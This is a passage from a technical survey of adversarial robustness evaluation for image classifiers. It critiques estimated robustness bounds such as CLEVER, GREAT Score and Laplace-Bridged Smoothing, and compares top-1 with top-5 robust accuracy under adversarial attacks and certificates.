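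Smoothing certifies the base network's majority vote over noisy copies of the input, so an attack on the base network alone does not give an upper bound on the smoothed classifier's robust accuracy. The tester has to attack the vote, averaging gradients over many noisy copies.

Lecuyer and colleagues attacked their certified model, averaging 20 noise draws at each step. On 1,000 ImageNet images, the version with mild noise kept more than 60% accuracy under attacks of ℓ2 size 0.5, while the original network kept 11%. Yet that version's certified accuracy was 59% for much smaller changes, below 0.09. Either the certificate greatly understated the model's robustness or the attack missed many harmful changes. The later improvement in the theorem shows that the certificate was loose, but the attack may also have been weak.

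### Does a certificate make a system secure?

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that certified robustness does not yet imply security. Their main point is that a certificate is about whether the model's answer can change, and does not guarantee that the answer is correct or that the image is unaltered. Benchmarks count a certificate only if the answer matches the true label, but a system in use does not have that label.

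A certified prediction can still be wrong. In an extreme case, a classifier gives the same class with a probability of 0.75 for every possible image. Smoothing certifies a radius of 0.67σ everywhere, although the classifier would be right on only one ImageNet image in 1,000. Smoothing can also certify the wrong answer for an adversarial example, if an attacker moves a picture of a retriever far enough into the region where the vote is "Labrador".

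The certificate is still useful if the attacker's budget is known. Suppose a system receives an image with a certified radius of 0.5, and the attacker's ℓ2 changes cannot exceed 0.4. The original image must then lie within the certified radius, so the vote would have given the same answer without the attack, though that answer may be wrong. Cullen and colleagues accept this guarantee but share the objection that real attackers need not keep to such a limit.

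They also warn that certificates can help attackers. The model's answer doesn't change within the certified radius around an image, so an attacker can skip that region and search further out. They therefore recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. This precaution makes sense against an attacker who can only submit images, but it offers little protection against the white-box attacker assumed in most robustness tests, who has the model and can calculate the same radius.

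## Can a robustness score be trusted when its bound is only estimated?

A robustness score built on an estimated bound can help compare models, but it cannot guarantee that any image is safe from attack. Like a certificate, the score uses a formula that would give a safe distance if every quantity in it were exact. If the testers estimate one of those quantities and err in the unsafe direction, the distance is too large.

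A guarantee based on sampling can still be valid. Randomized smoothing uses samples to estimate a share of votes, so the chance of a false certificate is known. Other scores need the maximum of some quantity over a region, and random samples alone cannot put an upper limit on a maximum. Suppose a gradient has length 3 almost everywhere and length 100 in one trillionth of the region. Half a million random points would almost certainly miss the steep part, and the estimated maximum would be 3 instead of 100. Missing the same part would change an estimated share by only one trillionth.

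### CLEVER

*Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) introduced the CLEVER score (Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness). It estimates how much an image has to change before the network can predict a different class.

Let g be the logit of the predicted class minus the logit of a target class. If g changes by at most K per unit of distance everywhere within a radius R of the image, the target class cannot overtake the predicted class within a distance of

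min(g/K, R).

If the golden retriever leads Labrador by 1.5 and K is 5, the safe distance is 0.3. This part is a theorem. K is a local Lipschitz constant, equal to the largest gradient norm of g in the region. It can be much smaller than a constant for the whole network, but nobody can calculate it exactly for a large network. CLEVER therefore estimates it:

1. Draw 1,024 random points within a radius of 5, compute the gradient norm of g at each, and keep the largest.
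2. Repeat this 500 times, which takes 512,000 gradients and gives 500 maxima.
3. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the maxima. Extreme value theory allows only three families of distribution for the maximum of many samples, and this is the one with a finite upper end.
4. Use that upper end as K.

Weng and colleagues found that the sampled maxima fit this distribution for nearly all images. But a good fit does not show that the samples reached the steepest part of the region. For a 224 by 224 image, almost every random point in an ℓ2 ball of radius 5 lies near its outer edge. The chance of drawing a point less than 4.99 from the image is below 1 in 10^130, while the best ℓ2 attack found adversarial examples less than 1 away on average. The samples therefore give no direct information about the gradients between an image and its nearest misclassified points.

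The next table gives average ℓ2 results on 100 ImageNet images, each with a random target class. The attack is Carlini-Wagner, which searches for the smallest change that produces the target label.

| Network | Attack distance | CLEVER score | Images whose score exceeds the attack distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 0.595 | 0.466 | 23% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.647 | 0.299 | 2% |
| MobileNet | 0.603 | 0.439 | 2% |

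A true lower bound cannot exceed a distance at which an attack succeeded. On Inception-v3, the score did exceed such a distance for 23% of the images, and for 25% when the target was the least likely class, so it was certainly too high for those images. A stronger attack could raise these percentages but not lower them. Weng and colleagues note that the excess was usually small.

Each network's average CLEVER score is below its average attack distance, as a lower bound should be, but the two measures rank the three networks in opposite orders. ResNet-50 is the most robust by attack distance and the least robust by CLEVER. For ℓ∞ changes, no score exceeded the distance found by an attack, but the scores were much looser bounds. With random targets they averaged about 0.002, while the better attack needed 0.010 to 0.012.

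### Eighteen ImageNet networks

Su and colleagues used CLEVER alongside attacks to compare 18 ordinary networks published between 2012 and 2017. They attacked 1,000 validation images but computed CLEVER for only 100 of them because it takes so much computation. Both methods suggested that more accurate networks were less robust. AlexNet was the most robust. A network's design also mattered more than its size, as networks of the same family were about equally robust whatever their size.

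They then fitted a line to six networks with the best trade-offs between accuracy and robustness. With random target classes and distances divided by the number of pixels, the results were:

- attack distance = (11 × ln(top-1 error) + 21) × 10⁻⁶;
- CLEVER score = (4.6 × ln(top-1 error) + 12.5) × 10⁻⁶.

Halving the error rate therefore goes with a drop of 7.6 × 10⁻⁶ in attack distance and 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ in CLEVER score. Putting three of the networks' accuracies into the formulas gives:

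| Network | Top-1 accuracy | Fitted attack distance (× 10⁻⁶) | Fitted CLEVER score (× 10⁻⁶) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.9% | 11.7 | 8.6 |
| VGG 16 | 71.5% | 7.2 | 6.7 |
| NASNet | 82.7% | 1.7 | 4.4 |

For NASNet, the supposed lower bound is more than twice the distance at which the attack succeeds. Rounding in the published formulas is too small to explain this. However, the lines are only approximate, they come from different numbers of images, and the comparison assumes that both measures use the same scale. The reversal is therefore a warning sign but not proof that NASNet's scores were too high. The general trend is better supported, because it appears in the attack results without CLEVER. It also held on the 327 images that all 18 networks classified correctly.

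### Goodfellow's objection and the reply

Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, argued that CLEVER has the same weakness as the attacks it was meant to replace, because it samples the model's gradients, which may be useless. He also argued that CLEVER's estimate of a bound should not be treated as a bound.

His counterexample adds a rounding step in front of an ordinary, vulnerable network:

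h(x) = ceil(255x)/255.

The function h rounds each pixel value up to the next multiple of 1/255. Images stored in the usual format already have such values, so their labels stay the same. But the derivative of h is zero almost everywhere, so every sampled gradient is zero. CLEVER then treats the network as constant and returns its highest possible score, although the network is as easy to fool as before.

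CLEVER's theorem excludes functions with sudden jumps. Goodfellow therefore replaced each jump with a steep ramp, which makes the function continuous, so the theorem applies. The true Lipschitz constant K is now enormous, but random points miss the ramps if they are narrow enough. He also pointed out that numerical rounding can erase gradients even in a network that wasn't designed to hide them. When this happens, a user can't tell from the CLEVER score whether the model is robust or the estimate has failed.

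In *On Extensions of CLEVER*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) replied that CLEVER is a tool for people with full access to the network. It uses logits, so a saturated softmax does not affect it. It also samples many points, which makes it likely to escape a small region with misleading gradients. For rounding and similar steps, they used BPDA, which ignores the step when computing gradients.

The test used a DenseNet-121 and 100 randomly chosen ImageNet validation images, excluding any the model misclassified. The table gives average ℓ2 scores for three target classes.

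| Processing before the network | Second most likely class | Random class | Least likely class |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.142 | 0.356 | 0.447 |
| Rounding to 3 bits per colour | 0.102 | 0.262 | 0.347 |
| JPEG compression | 0.115 | 0.278 | 0.363 |

Neither step inflated the score. The reply therefore works for a masking step that the tester knows about and can replace, but it doesn't solve the problem of silent failure. Using logits avoids saturation in the final softmax, but Goodfellow's example involved saturated units inside the network. Even with perfect gradients, the maximum would still be an estimate.

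Weng and colleagues also derived a second-order score, which uses the gradient at the image and an estimate of the function's curvature nearby. It requires smooth networks, and they tested it only on CIFAR-10. With random targets, its average was 0.036, compared with 0.049 for ordinary CLEVER and 0.264 for the attack. The score still depends on a sampled maximum, in this case of the curvature.

### Two bounds from the loss

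Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable Input Gradient Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*, derived two bounds that take much less computation per image. Their loss is the probability margin from the section on first-order attacks,

L(x) = max_{i≠y} p_i − p_y,

which an attack has to raise to at least 0. The distance from L(x) to 0 is the loss gap. For the original golden retriever picture, L is −0.54 and the loss gap is 0.54.

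The first bound assumes that the loss rises by at most K per unit of distance, for every image:

L(x + δ) ≤ L(x) + K × ‖δ‖.

A misclassification requires the left side to reach 0, so

‖δ‖ ≥ −L(x)/K.

This bound is often very loose because K must be at least as large as the steepest gradient anywhere, even if the loss is nearly flat around the image.

The second bound uses the gradient at the image itself. The gradient gives a linear approximation of the loss, and ω(ε) is the most by which the true loss can exceed that approximation, for any image and any change up to size ε. This gives

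L(x + δ) ≤ L(x) + ‖δ‖ × ‖∇L(x)‖ + ω(ε).

The gradient norm is ℓ2 for ℓ2 changes and ℓ1 (the sum of absolute values) for ℓ∞ changes. The image is safe up to distance ε if

(−L(x) − ω(ε)) / ‖∇L(x)‖ ≥ ε.

For one of their ImageNet networks, Finlay and Oberman measured a maximum ℓ2 gradient norm of 2.12, an average of 0.27 and an ω(1) of 0.021. Suppose the gradient norm at the retriever image equals the average. The first bound is 0.54/2.12, or 0.25. The second is (0.54 − 0.021)/0.27, or 1.92. Because 1.92 is above 1, the image counts as safe up to distance 1.

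Both bounds are valid if K and ω(ε) are correct. Finlay and Oberman call the bounds heuristic in practice because K and ω(ε) can only be estimated for large networks. They sample batches of images, and also changes to those images for ω(ε), then fit an extreme value distribution to the largest values from the batches, as CLEVER does. Random changes usually miss the direction that raises the loss most, so a sampled ω(ε) can easily be too small. Once K and ω(ε) are estimated, each image needs only one evaluation of the network and one gradient, compared with 512,000 gradients for CLEVER.

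### The ImageNet experiment

The bounds suggest that a network with small gradients should be more robust, so Finlay and Oberman added a penalty of λ/2 times the squared gradient norm to the training loss. They estimated the norm by moving the image a small distance along its gradient and measuring the change in loss, which avoids the heavy computation of a second derivative.

They trained three ResNet-50 networks and attacked 1,000 randomly selected ImageNet images with four methods, including PGD and a gradient-free attack. For each image, they kept the smallest successful change. The table gives top-5 error, not top-1. "Bound" is the highest error that the second bound allows.

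| Training | Clean error | Attack, ℓ∞ 2/255 | Bound, ℓ∞ 2/255 | Attack, ℓ∞ 8/255 | Bound, ℓ∞ 8/255 | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6.94% | 90.21% | 100% | 98.94% | 100% | 20.30 hours |
| Penalty, λ = 0.1 | 7.66% | 70.56% | 74.7% | 97.53% | 100% | 32.60 hours |
| Penalty, λ = 1 | 10.26% | 52.79% | 63.7% | 95.93% | 100% | 33.87 hours |

At 2/255, the stronger penalty reduced error under attack by 37 percentage points and raised clean error by about 3. At 8/255, all three networks failed on nearly every image. The first bound was useless in this test because it allowed 100% error at every distance.

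For ℓ2 changes, they reported the average distance to the nearest misclassified image.

| Training | First bound | Second bound | Closest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.036 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Penalty, λ = 0.1 | 0.13 | 0.96 | 1.14 |
| Penalty, λ = 1 | 0.26 | 1.23 | 1.75 |

The networks rank in the same order on all three measures, and the second bound is much closer to the attack results than the first. But this is only an advantage if the bound holds for each image. Finlay and Oberman acknowledge that it fails on some test images because ω(ε) is difficult to estimate.

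Their CIFAR-10 results show failures large enough to appear in the totals. These figures are top-1 errors under ℓ∞ changes.

| CIFAR-10 training | Test budget | Maximum error according to the bound | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, 2/255 | 2/255 | 16.02% | 16.80% |
| Gradient penalty, λ = 0.1 | 2/255 | 19.40% | 24.92% |
| Gradient penalty, λ = 1 | 8/255 | 55.30% | 58.69% |

In the second row, the bound must be false for at least 5.5% of the images. The ImageNet totals show no such contradiction, but false bounds on some images can go unnoticed in the totals if the bound is too cautious on others. The 63.7% is therefore an estimate of the worst possible error, and the proven limit could be as high as 100%.

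The attack results are stronger evidence that the penalty helps, and later work also supports its use. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba, 2024) reports that a Swin-B transformer trained with a similar penalty reached 51.58% top-1 accuracy under AutoAttack at ℓ∞ 4/255, compared with 56.12% for adversarial training. Each training batch took about 63% as much time as with adversarial training. The penalty worked only with smooth activation functions. It barely improved robustness at this strength in a ResNet-50 with the usual ReLU units, whose slope changes abruptly. Such changes also make a linear approximation less reliable, and ω(ε) is supposed to cover the error in that approximation.

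### GREAT Score

*GREAT Score* (Li, Chen and Ho, 2024) estimates one robustness score for the whole model, using pictures from an image generator instead of the test images. Each picture's score is the true label's probability minus the highest wrong-class probability, with negative values set to zero, multiplied by √(π/2), or about 1.25. The model's score is the average over all the pictures.

Li and colleagues interpret this as an average ℓ2 distance within which no attack can succeed. They also bound the error from using a finite number of pictures. Even if the guarantee holds, it covers only the average over the generator's pictures, so it gives no safe distance for a particular photograph. It applies to real photographs only as far as the generator imitates them well.

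The factor √(π/2) is a more serious problem. It is correct for a classifier whose probabilities are averages over Gaussian noise with σ = 1, because such averages change only gradually as the image changes. It may not apply to an ordinary network, whose probabilities can change abruptly. The golden retriever example in the first section shows what can go wrong.

| Logits | Probability gap | Score for this image |
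|---|---|---|
| Halved | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Original | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| Multiplied by 100 | 1.00 | 1.25 |

The distance to the nearest misclassified image is the same in all three rows, because rescaling does not change which class the network predicts. If that distance is 0.1, the second and third scores are false bounds. Attacks by Rusak and colleagues on an ordinary ResNet-50 showed that distances this small are common. The average has the same problem, because a network can be fully confident on every generated picture and still misclassify an image close to each one.

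The score may still be useful for ranking models, and computing it takes only one evaluation of the network per picture. But for a network without noise averaging, it measures average confidence and does not establish a distance within which no change to the picture can alter the prediction.

### Laplace-Bridged Smoothing

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) presents Laplace-Bridged Smoothing (LBS), a method meant to avoid the 100,000 network evaluations that ordinary smoothing needs for each image. LBS predicts the effect of noise from the network's behaviour at the original image.

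1. Run the network once and compute how its internal features change with small changes to the pixels.
2. Assume that the features change linearly under the noise, and approximate the resulting logits with a Gaussian distribution. This step also includes some uncertainty about the weights in the last layer.
3. Convert the result to a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over lists of probabilities that add up to 1. The conversion formula ignores correlations between the logits.
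4. Draw 100,000 lists of probabilities from that distribution and count how often the predicted class comes first.
5. Calculate a lower confidence limit on that share, and put it into the usual smoothing formula, σ × Φ⁻¹(pA).

The table gives the reported ImageNet results for σ = 0.5. LBS used a ViT-B/16 transformer trained without noise.

| Method | Radius 0 | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Seconds per image |
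|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary smoothing, no noise in training | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 123.5 |
| Ordinary smoothing, noise in training | 56.5% | 52.7% | 45.4% | 34.6% | 123.5 |
| LBS, no noise in training | 67.0% | 62.5% | 58.2% | 46.5% | 10.8 |

The approximation in LBS invalidates the formal guarantee of randomized smoothing, although Lin and colleagues claim that LBS keeps it. The smoothing theorem requires a lower bound on the share of real noisy copies that receive a given label, but LBS gives one for a share of draws from the Dirichlet distribution. Its confidence level accounts for random variation in those draws but not for the difference between the Dirichlet distribution and the network's real outputs, which more draws would not reduce.

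That difference may be large. The linear approximation assumes small noise, but at σ = 0.5 the noise on a 224 by 224 image has an ℓ2 length of about 194, which is half the distance from an entirely black image to an entirely white one.

Lin and colleagues prove a bound on one of the errors, the Kullback-Leibler divergence (a measure of how much two distributions differ) between the Dirichlet distribution and the one that follows from Gaussian logits. The proof doesn't cover the earlier step from the real network to Gaussian logits, and it assumes that the logits vary little. The certification procedure also never subtracts the resulting error from pA. Even a divergence of 0.02 allows pA to be wrong by up to 0.1. If the true pA were 0.85 instead of 0.95, the radius at σ = 0.5 would fall from 0.82 to 0.52.

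The reported results give reason for doubt. At radius 0, ordinary smoothing certifies an image if the true label gets slightly more than half of the votes. Networks trained without noise met this condition on 0.4% of the images when votes were actually sampled, but on 67.0% according to LBS. If both figures are for the same network, nearly all the LBS certificates are false. Lin and colleagues do not name the network behind the 0.4%, so a difference in design could explain part of the gap. They could settle the question by counting real votes on the ViT-B/16 and comparing the shares image by image.

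Training with noise provides another test, because it should make the real votes more stable. On CIFAR-10, it raised ordinary smoothing's accuracy at radius 0 from 8.4% to 63.4%. LBS scores, however, fell slightly with noise training. Lin and colleagues attribute the drop to changes in the logits that make their approximation less accurate. Even with that explanation, LBS does not measure the votes reliably if its scores fall when the votes become more stable.

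### What to ask of an estimated bound

Some checks require only a little extra work from the testers:

- **How many individual images contradict the bound?** A strong attack on the same images should never succeed within the claimed safe distance. A paper should report the number of violations, because averages can hide them.
- **Does the score fall when the testers draw more samples?** If an estimated maximum keeps rising, the safe distance was too large. A stable result is weaker evidence, since random samples may keep missing the same steep region.
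- **Does rescaling the logits change the score?** It leaves every adversarial example in place. CLEVER passes this test because the logit gap and its gradient grow together, but GREAT Score does not.
- **Which classifier and which images does the guarantee cover?** It may apply only to a noisy vote, or only to an average over generated pictures.
- **What does the stated confidence level include?** A 99.9% level means little if it leaves out the error of an approximation made before the sampling.

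An estimated bound can be higher or lower than the true robust accuracy, so a results table should not list it as certified accuracy.

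## What changes when top-5 accuracy is measured instead of top-1?

A classifier's top-5 robust accuracy is at least as high as its top-1 robust accuracy at the same attack budget, because the attacker has to raise five wrong classes above the true label instead of one. This added requirement gives an ordinary ImageNet network little protection. In one test, an ℓ∞ change averaging less than 1/255 pushed the true label out of the top five.

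### The top-5 margin

The ordinary margin compares the true label's logit with the largest logit among the other classes. The top-k margin uses the k-th largest instead:

m_k = z_y − (the k-th largest logit among the other classes).

If there are no ties, the true label is among the k highest-scoring classes exactly when m_k is positive. When k = 1, m_k is the ordinary margin.

The fifth-largest logit can't exceed the largest, so m_5 is never below m_1. If m_1 stays positive under every allowed change, m_5 does too. Every image that is robust by top-1 is therefore robust by top-5, and a top-1 certificate also proves top-5 robustness.

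An attack that causes a top-1 error does not necessarily cause a top-5 error, because the true label may only have dropped to second place. So although a model's AutoAttack score on RobustBench is an upper bound on its top-1 robust accuracy, its top-5 robust accuracy could be higher than that score.

Top-1 and top-5 accuracy are comparable only under the same attack, because top-5 accuracy after a strong attack can be far below top-1 accuracy after a weak one.

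### Top-5 needs its own attack

An attack that stops at the first top-1 error makes a model's top-5 robustness look higher than it is. The table shows a hypothetical model with seven classes, where A is the true label. The last three columns show the results of different attacks with the same budget.

| | Original | Stops at the first top-1 error | Keeps lowering the top-1 margin | Lowers the top-5 margin |
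|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (true label) | 9.0 | 7.9 | 6.5 | 6.3 |
| B | 7.5 | 8.0 | 10.4 | 7.2 |
| C | 6.5 | 6.6 | 6.4 | 6.9 |
| D | 6.0 | 6.1 | 6.0 | 6.8 |
| E | 5.5 | 5.6 | 5.5 | 6.6 |
| F | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 6.5 |
| G | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.4 | 4.9 |
| Top-1 margin | +1.5 | −0.1 | −3.9 | −0.9 |
| Top-5 margin | +4.0 | +2.9 | +1.5 | −0.2 |
| Rank of A | 1 | 2 | 2 | 6 |

The first attack stops as soon as B overtakes A. The second continues but uses the rest of the budget to raise B's score, so A stays in second place. Only the last attack pushes A out of the top five, which shows that the image is not top-5 robust at this budget, although this attack leaves a less negative top-1 margin than the second does.

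In *Adversarial Distillation for Ordered Top-k Attacks*, Zhang and Wu (2019) measured how far common attacks push the true label down the model's ranking. They attacked a ResNet-50 on 1,000 validation images that it had classified correctly. The Carlini-Wagner attacks look for the smallest ℓ2 change that makes the model predict a chosen label, and the "long" version runs for 1,000 iterations per search step instead of 30. The other three attacks are untargeted and use an ℓ∞ budget of about 16/255.

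| Attack | Top-1 success rate | True label still in the top five | Average rank of the true label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner, long | 100% | 87.0% | 2.6 |
| Carlini-Wagner, short | 99.9% | 50.5% | 20.4 |
| FGSM | 80.7% | 37.8% | 44.2 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 100% | 6.7% | 306.5 |
| PGD with momentum, 10 steps | 99.9% | 1.9% | 404.4 |

The long Carlini-Wagner attack succeeds on every image under top-1 accuracy, but 87% of its images would still count as correct under top-5. It finds the smallest changes, so it rarely pushes the true label further down the ranking than a top-1 error requires. PGD makes much larger changes and raises the cross-entropy, which keeps pushing the true label down after the first mistake. But PGD does not directly optimize the top-5 margin, so it may leave the true label in the top five when a better attack would not.

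### Images with more than one right answer

Top-5 scoring suits ImageNet because its single labels are often arbitrary, as in the earlier example of the strawberry and the apple.

*Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) collected new annotations for the validation set, called Reassessed Labels (ReaL), which allow several valid labels per image and remove more than half of the original labelling mistakes. The best models of the time had begun to outperform the original labels when both were scored against ReaL.

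*Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) reports that 33.3% of images have several valid labels, compared with 14.9% in ReaL and between 11.0% and 21.6% in three other projects. The paper attributes its higher figure to a more exhaustive search for labels.

*Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) cites an estimate that about 20% of the validation labels are wrong. It also describes groups of duplicate images in which every copy has a different label. A deterministic classifier makes the same predictions for identical copies, so it can be right on only one copy when measured by top-1 accuracy, but on up to five when measured by top-5.

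These labels also affect robustness scores. If a picture shows two objects, a good network may give both classes similarly high logits. A tiny change to the image can then swap their ranking, and a top-1 test counts the image as a failure even though both answers are valid.

### Which mistakes does top-5 forgive?

Top-5 scoring does not penalise many harmless confusions. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) calls mistaking one breed of sled dog for another uninteresting. *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024) describes a study of the errors that models still made on ImageNet images with several valid labels, which found that nearly half of these errors were valid alternatives. But even for the most advanced models, people could readily recognise about 40% of the errors as mistakes.

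Top-5 accuracy can also be high despite harmful mistakes, because it doesn't depend on which class ranks first. If a network ranks "airliner" first and "golden retriever" second for a picture of a retriever, the image counts as correct. In the table above, the network's first answer after the long Carlini-Wagner attack was always the attacker's label. Zhang and Wu chose these labels at random in their standard test, so most had nothing to do with the picture.

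Top-5 accuracy can also be too strict. If five similar dog breeds all rank above the correct one, the image counts as a failure, although the confusion may be harmless.

The right score depends partly on how a system uses the answers. *Geometry-Inspired Top-k Adversarial Perturbations* (Tursynbek, Petiushko and Oseledets, 2020) points to search engines and image-labelling services that show users several likely classes. A person can find the right label in such a list even when it isn't first. Top-1 is the relevant score for a program that acts on the first answer, because a correct label in second place doesn't help it.

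Kurakin and colleagues instead addressed harmless confusions by keeping the top-1 score and also using the least-likely-class attack described earlier, whose target usually looks nothing like the true class. Each successful attack therefore causes a more serious error, but resisting it is weaker evidence of robustness, as with any targeted attack.

### Early papers reported both scores

Kurakin and colleagues tested an ordinary Inception v3 on all 50,000 validation images. FGSM with an ℓ∞ budget of only 2/255 roughly halved its top-1 accuracy and reduced its top-5 accuracy by about 40%.

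They also printed attacked images, photographed them with a phone and classified the photographs. Each row below comes from a separate random sample of 102 images, so the margin of error is up to about ten percentage points. Each row lists top-1 accuracy, then top-5 accuracy.

| Attack | ℓ∞ budget | Original files | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 4/255 | 33.3% / 51.0% | 52.9% / 79.4% |
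| Many steps | 4/255 | 12.7% / 24.5% | 48.0% / 80.4% |
| Many steps, least likely class | 4/255 | 9.8% / 24.5% | 75.8% / 85.9% |
| One step | 16/255 | 36.3% / 58.8% | 36.4% / 67.7% |
| Many steps | 16/255 | 28.4% / 31.4% | 49.0% / 75.0% |
| Many steps, least likely class | 16/255 | 1.0% / 1.0% | 60.0% / 83.3% |

Printing and photographing the images undid many of the attacks, especially the many-step ones, which rely on finer patterns. They also undid top-5 errors more often than top-1 errors. For the one-step attack at 16/255, they reversed 12.5% of the top-1 errors and 40.0% of the top-5 errors. This makes sense because reversing a top-5 error only requires the true label to return to the top five.

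Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, examined a network that had learned to weaken one-step attacks during training. They suspected that the loss was so uneven near each image that the first gradient was misleading. Their new attack uses half of the perturbation budget for a random step, then follows the gradient. The next table gives accuracy on 10,000 images at ℓ∞ 16/256, calculated from the published error rates. All three white-box attacks aim for the least likely class.

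| Attack | Ordinary Inception v3, top-1 / top-5 | Trained on one-step attacks, top-1 / top-5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.0% / 93.9% | 78.0% / 93.9% |
| One step | 30.4% / 57.3% | 73.4% / 91.0% |
| Random step, then one step | 20.0% / 42.9% | 35.2% / 62.9% |
| Two steps | 13.7% / 29.8% | 41.7% / 70.4% |

Against the trained network, a random step followed by one gradient step was a stronger attack than two gradient steps, so the network's gradients close to the image were a poor guide for the attack.

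The gap between top-1 and top-5 accuracy also depends on the strength of the attack. For the trained network, it is 16 points without an attack and 28 points after the random-step attack, so one score can't be converted into the other by adding or subtracting a fixed number of points. A similarly trained network kept only 5.5% top-5 accuracy in the earlier experiments, which used 20-step attacks at a nearly identical budget. The top-5 score of 62.9% therefore mostly reflected a weak attack.

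Tramèr and colleagues then trained new networks partly on images that they had attacked using other, fixed networks. The network being trained can't weaken those attacks by changing its own gradients. They tested the new networks with 20 black-box attacks made using networks that weren't used in the training. Under the most damaging of these attacks, the best Inception v3 had 66.6% top-1 and 89.3% top-5 accuracy, compared with 59.2% and 82.6% for the network in the table. It was still about as vulnerable as that network to the stronger white-box attacks, so the gains in top-1 and top-5 accuracy hold only against attackers without access to the model.

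### Why recent scores are top-1

Finlay and Oberman still reported top-5 errors in 2019, but the earlier sections give only top-1 scores for newer models. One likely reason is that RobustBench uses the same format for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, and five guesses would cover half of CIFAR-10's classes. Another is that the best networks' top-5 errors on unaltered ImageNet images were already so low by 2017 that they left little room for comparison.

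AutoAttack is also built for top-1. Once one of its attacks changes the model's first answer, it counts the image as a failure and stops attacking it. Re-scoring the saved images therefore doesn't give a useful top-5 score, since many of them may resemble the second column of the seven-class example. The tester has to run a new attack that continues until the true label leaves the top five.

### Attacks built for the top five

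Tursynbek and colleagues extended the DeepFool attack to create **kFool**. DeepFool treats the boundaries between classes as flat and moves the image straight towards the nearest one. This usually just swaps the two leading classes, and it can even move the image further from another boundary.

kFool moves towards k boundaries at once. Let u_i be the direction of the shortest path to boundary i, with length 1, and d_i the distance. The attack moves in the direction u_1 + … + u_k by a distance of

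(d_1 + … + d_k) / ‖u_1 + … + u_k‖.

Suppose two boundaries are at right angles and each is 0.4 away. A DeepFool step of length 0.4 reaches one and gets no closer to the other. A kFool step of length 0.8/√2, or about 0.57, reaches both. Real boundaries curve, so kFool recalculates the directions and repeats until the original label is outside the top k.

On an ordinary ResNet-18, the ℓ∞ version of kFool needed changes about 2.75 times as large to push the label out of the top five as DeepFool needed to cause a top-1 mistake. Tursynbek and colleagues give sizes relative to the image's largest pixel value, which averages about 250 on the scale from 0 to 255, so the changes averaged about 0.8/255 for top-5 and 0.3/255 for top-1. They count the network's original answer as the true label, even where it is wrong. Adversarially trained networks required larger changes, so training against top-1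 attacks also improved top-5 robustness.

kFool is fast but doesn't find the smallest changes. It took 0.68 seconds per ImageNet image, compared with 33.3 seconds for a top-5 version of the Carlini-Wagner attack, but its ℓ2 changes were about twice as large.

They also searched for a single pattern that works on most images. With an ℓ∞ budget of 10/255, a pattern designed for top-3 pushed the label out of the top three on 67.2% of 40,000 validation images for ResNet-18 and 85.5% for MobileNetV2. A pattern designed only for top-1 did so on 66.0% and 80.3%. At this larger budget, much of the top-3 damage therefore didn't require a pattern designed for top-3.

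**Ordered attacks.** Zhang and Wu pursue a harder goal of making five chosen labels appear in the top five in a chosen order. They first set the probabilities they want the network to output by giving the five targets logits of 10, 9.7, 9.4, 9.1 and 8.8. If all the other classes have logits near 0, the targets' probabilities are about 33%, 24%, 18%, 13% and 10%. The attack then changes the image to bring the network's output close to these probabilities, with a penalty on the size of the change.

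With random targets and a long search, the top-5 attack succeeded on every test image for ResNet-50. The average ℓ2 change was 1.35, compared with 0.47 for one random top-1 target. An extended Carlini-Wagner attack also succeeded on every image, but its average change was 2.16. With a short search, the first attack succeeded on 80.7% of images and the extended Carlini-Wagner attack on 29.3%.

The average change fell sharply, to 0.65, when Zhang and Wu targeted the five wrong classes that already had the highest scores. An attacker who only wants to remove the true label can choose these easy targets and ignore their order, which helps explain why top-5 protects ordinary networks so little.

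*QuadAttack* (2023) applies quadratic programming, a standard method for optimising under constraints, to the same ordered problem. It compares the result with both of these attacks and includes tests with ten ordered targets.

### Certificates for the top five

*Certified Robustness for Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations via Randomized Smoothing* (Jia, Cao and colleagues, 2019) extends the majority vote over noisy copies to top-k answers. The true label drops out of the top five only if five other classes each get at least as many votes. The proof relies on the fact that the class with the fewest votes in a group can't have more votes than the group's average.

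Let p be the true label's share of the votes. Take the five strongest other classes, and let S_t be the combined share of the t weakest among them. For each t from 1 to 5, the tester solves

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − R/σ) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(S_t) + R/σ) / t

for R. The left side is the lowest share that the true label could have after a change of length R. The right side is the highest average share that the group could have. The certified radius is the largest of the five solutions, and with k = 1 the formula gives the ordinary smoothing radius.

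Suppose Labrador gets 45% of the votes, the true label golden retriever gets 30%, and the next four classes get 10%, 5%, 4% and 3%. The top-1 prediction is wrong, so no top-1 certificate can count as correct. With σ = 0.5, the equation gives R = 0.34 for t = 1, 0.36 for t = 3 and 0.23 for t = 5. Golden retriever therefore provably stays in the top five within the largest radius, 0.36.

If the tester knows only a lower bound on p, the formula simplifies. All other votes form one group with a share of 1 − p, and the true label is safe while its share stays above one sixth. The radius is then

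σ × (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(1/6)) ≈ σ × (Φ⁻¹(p) + 0.97).

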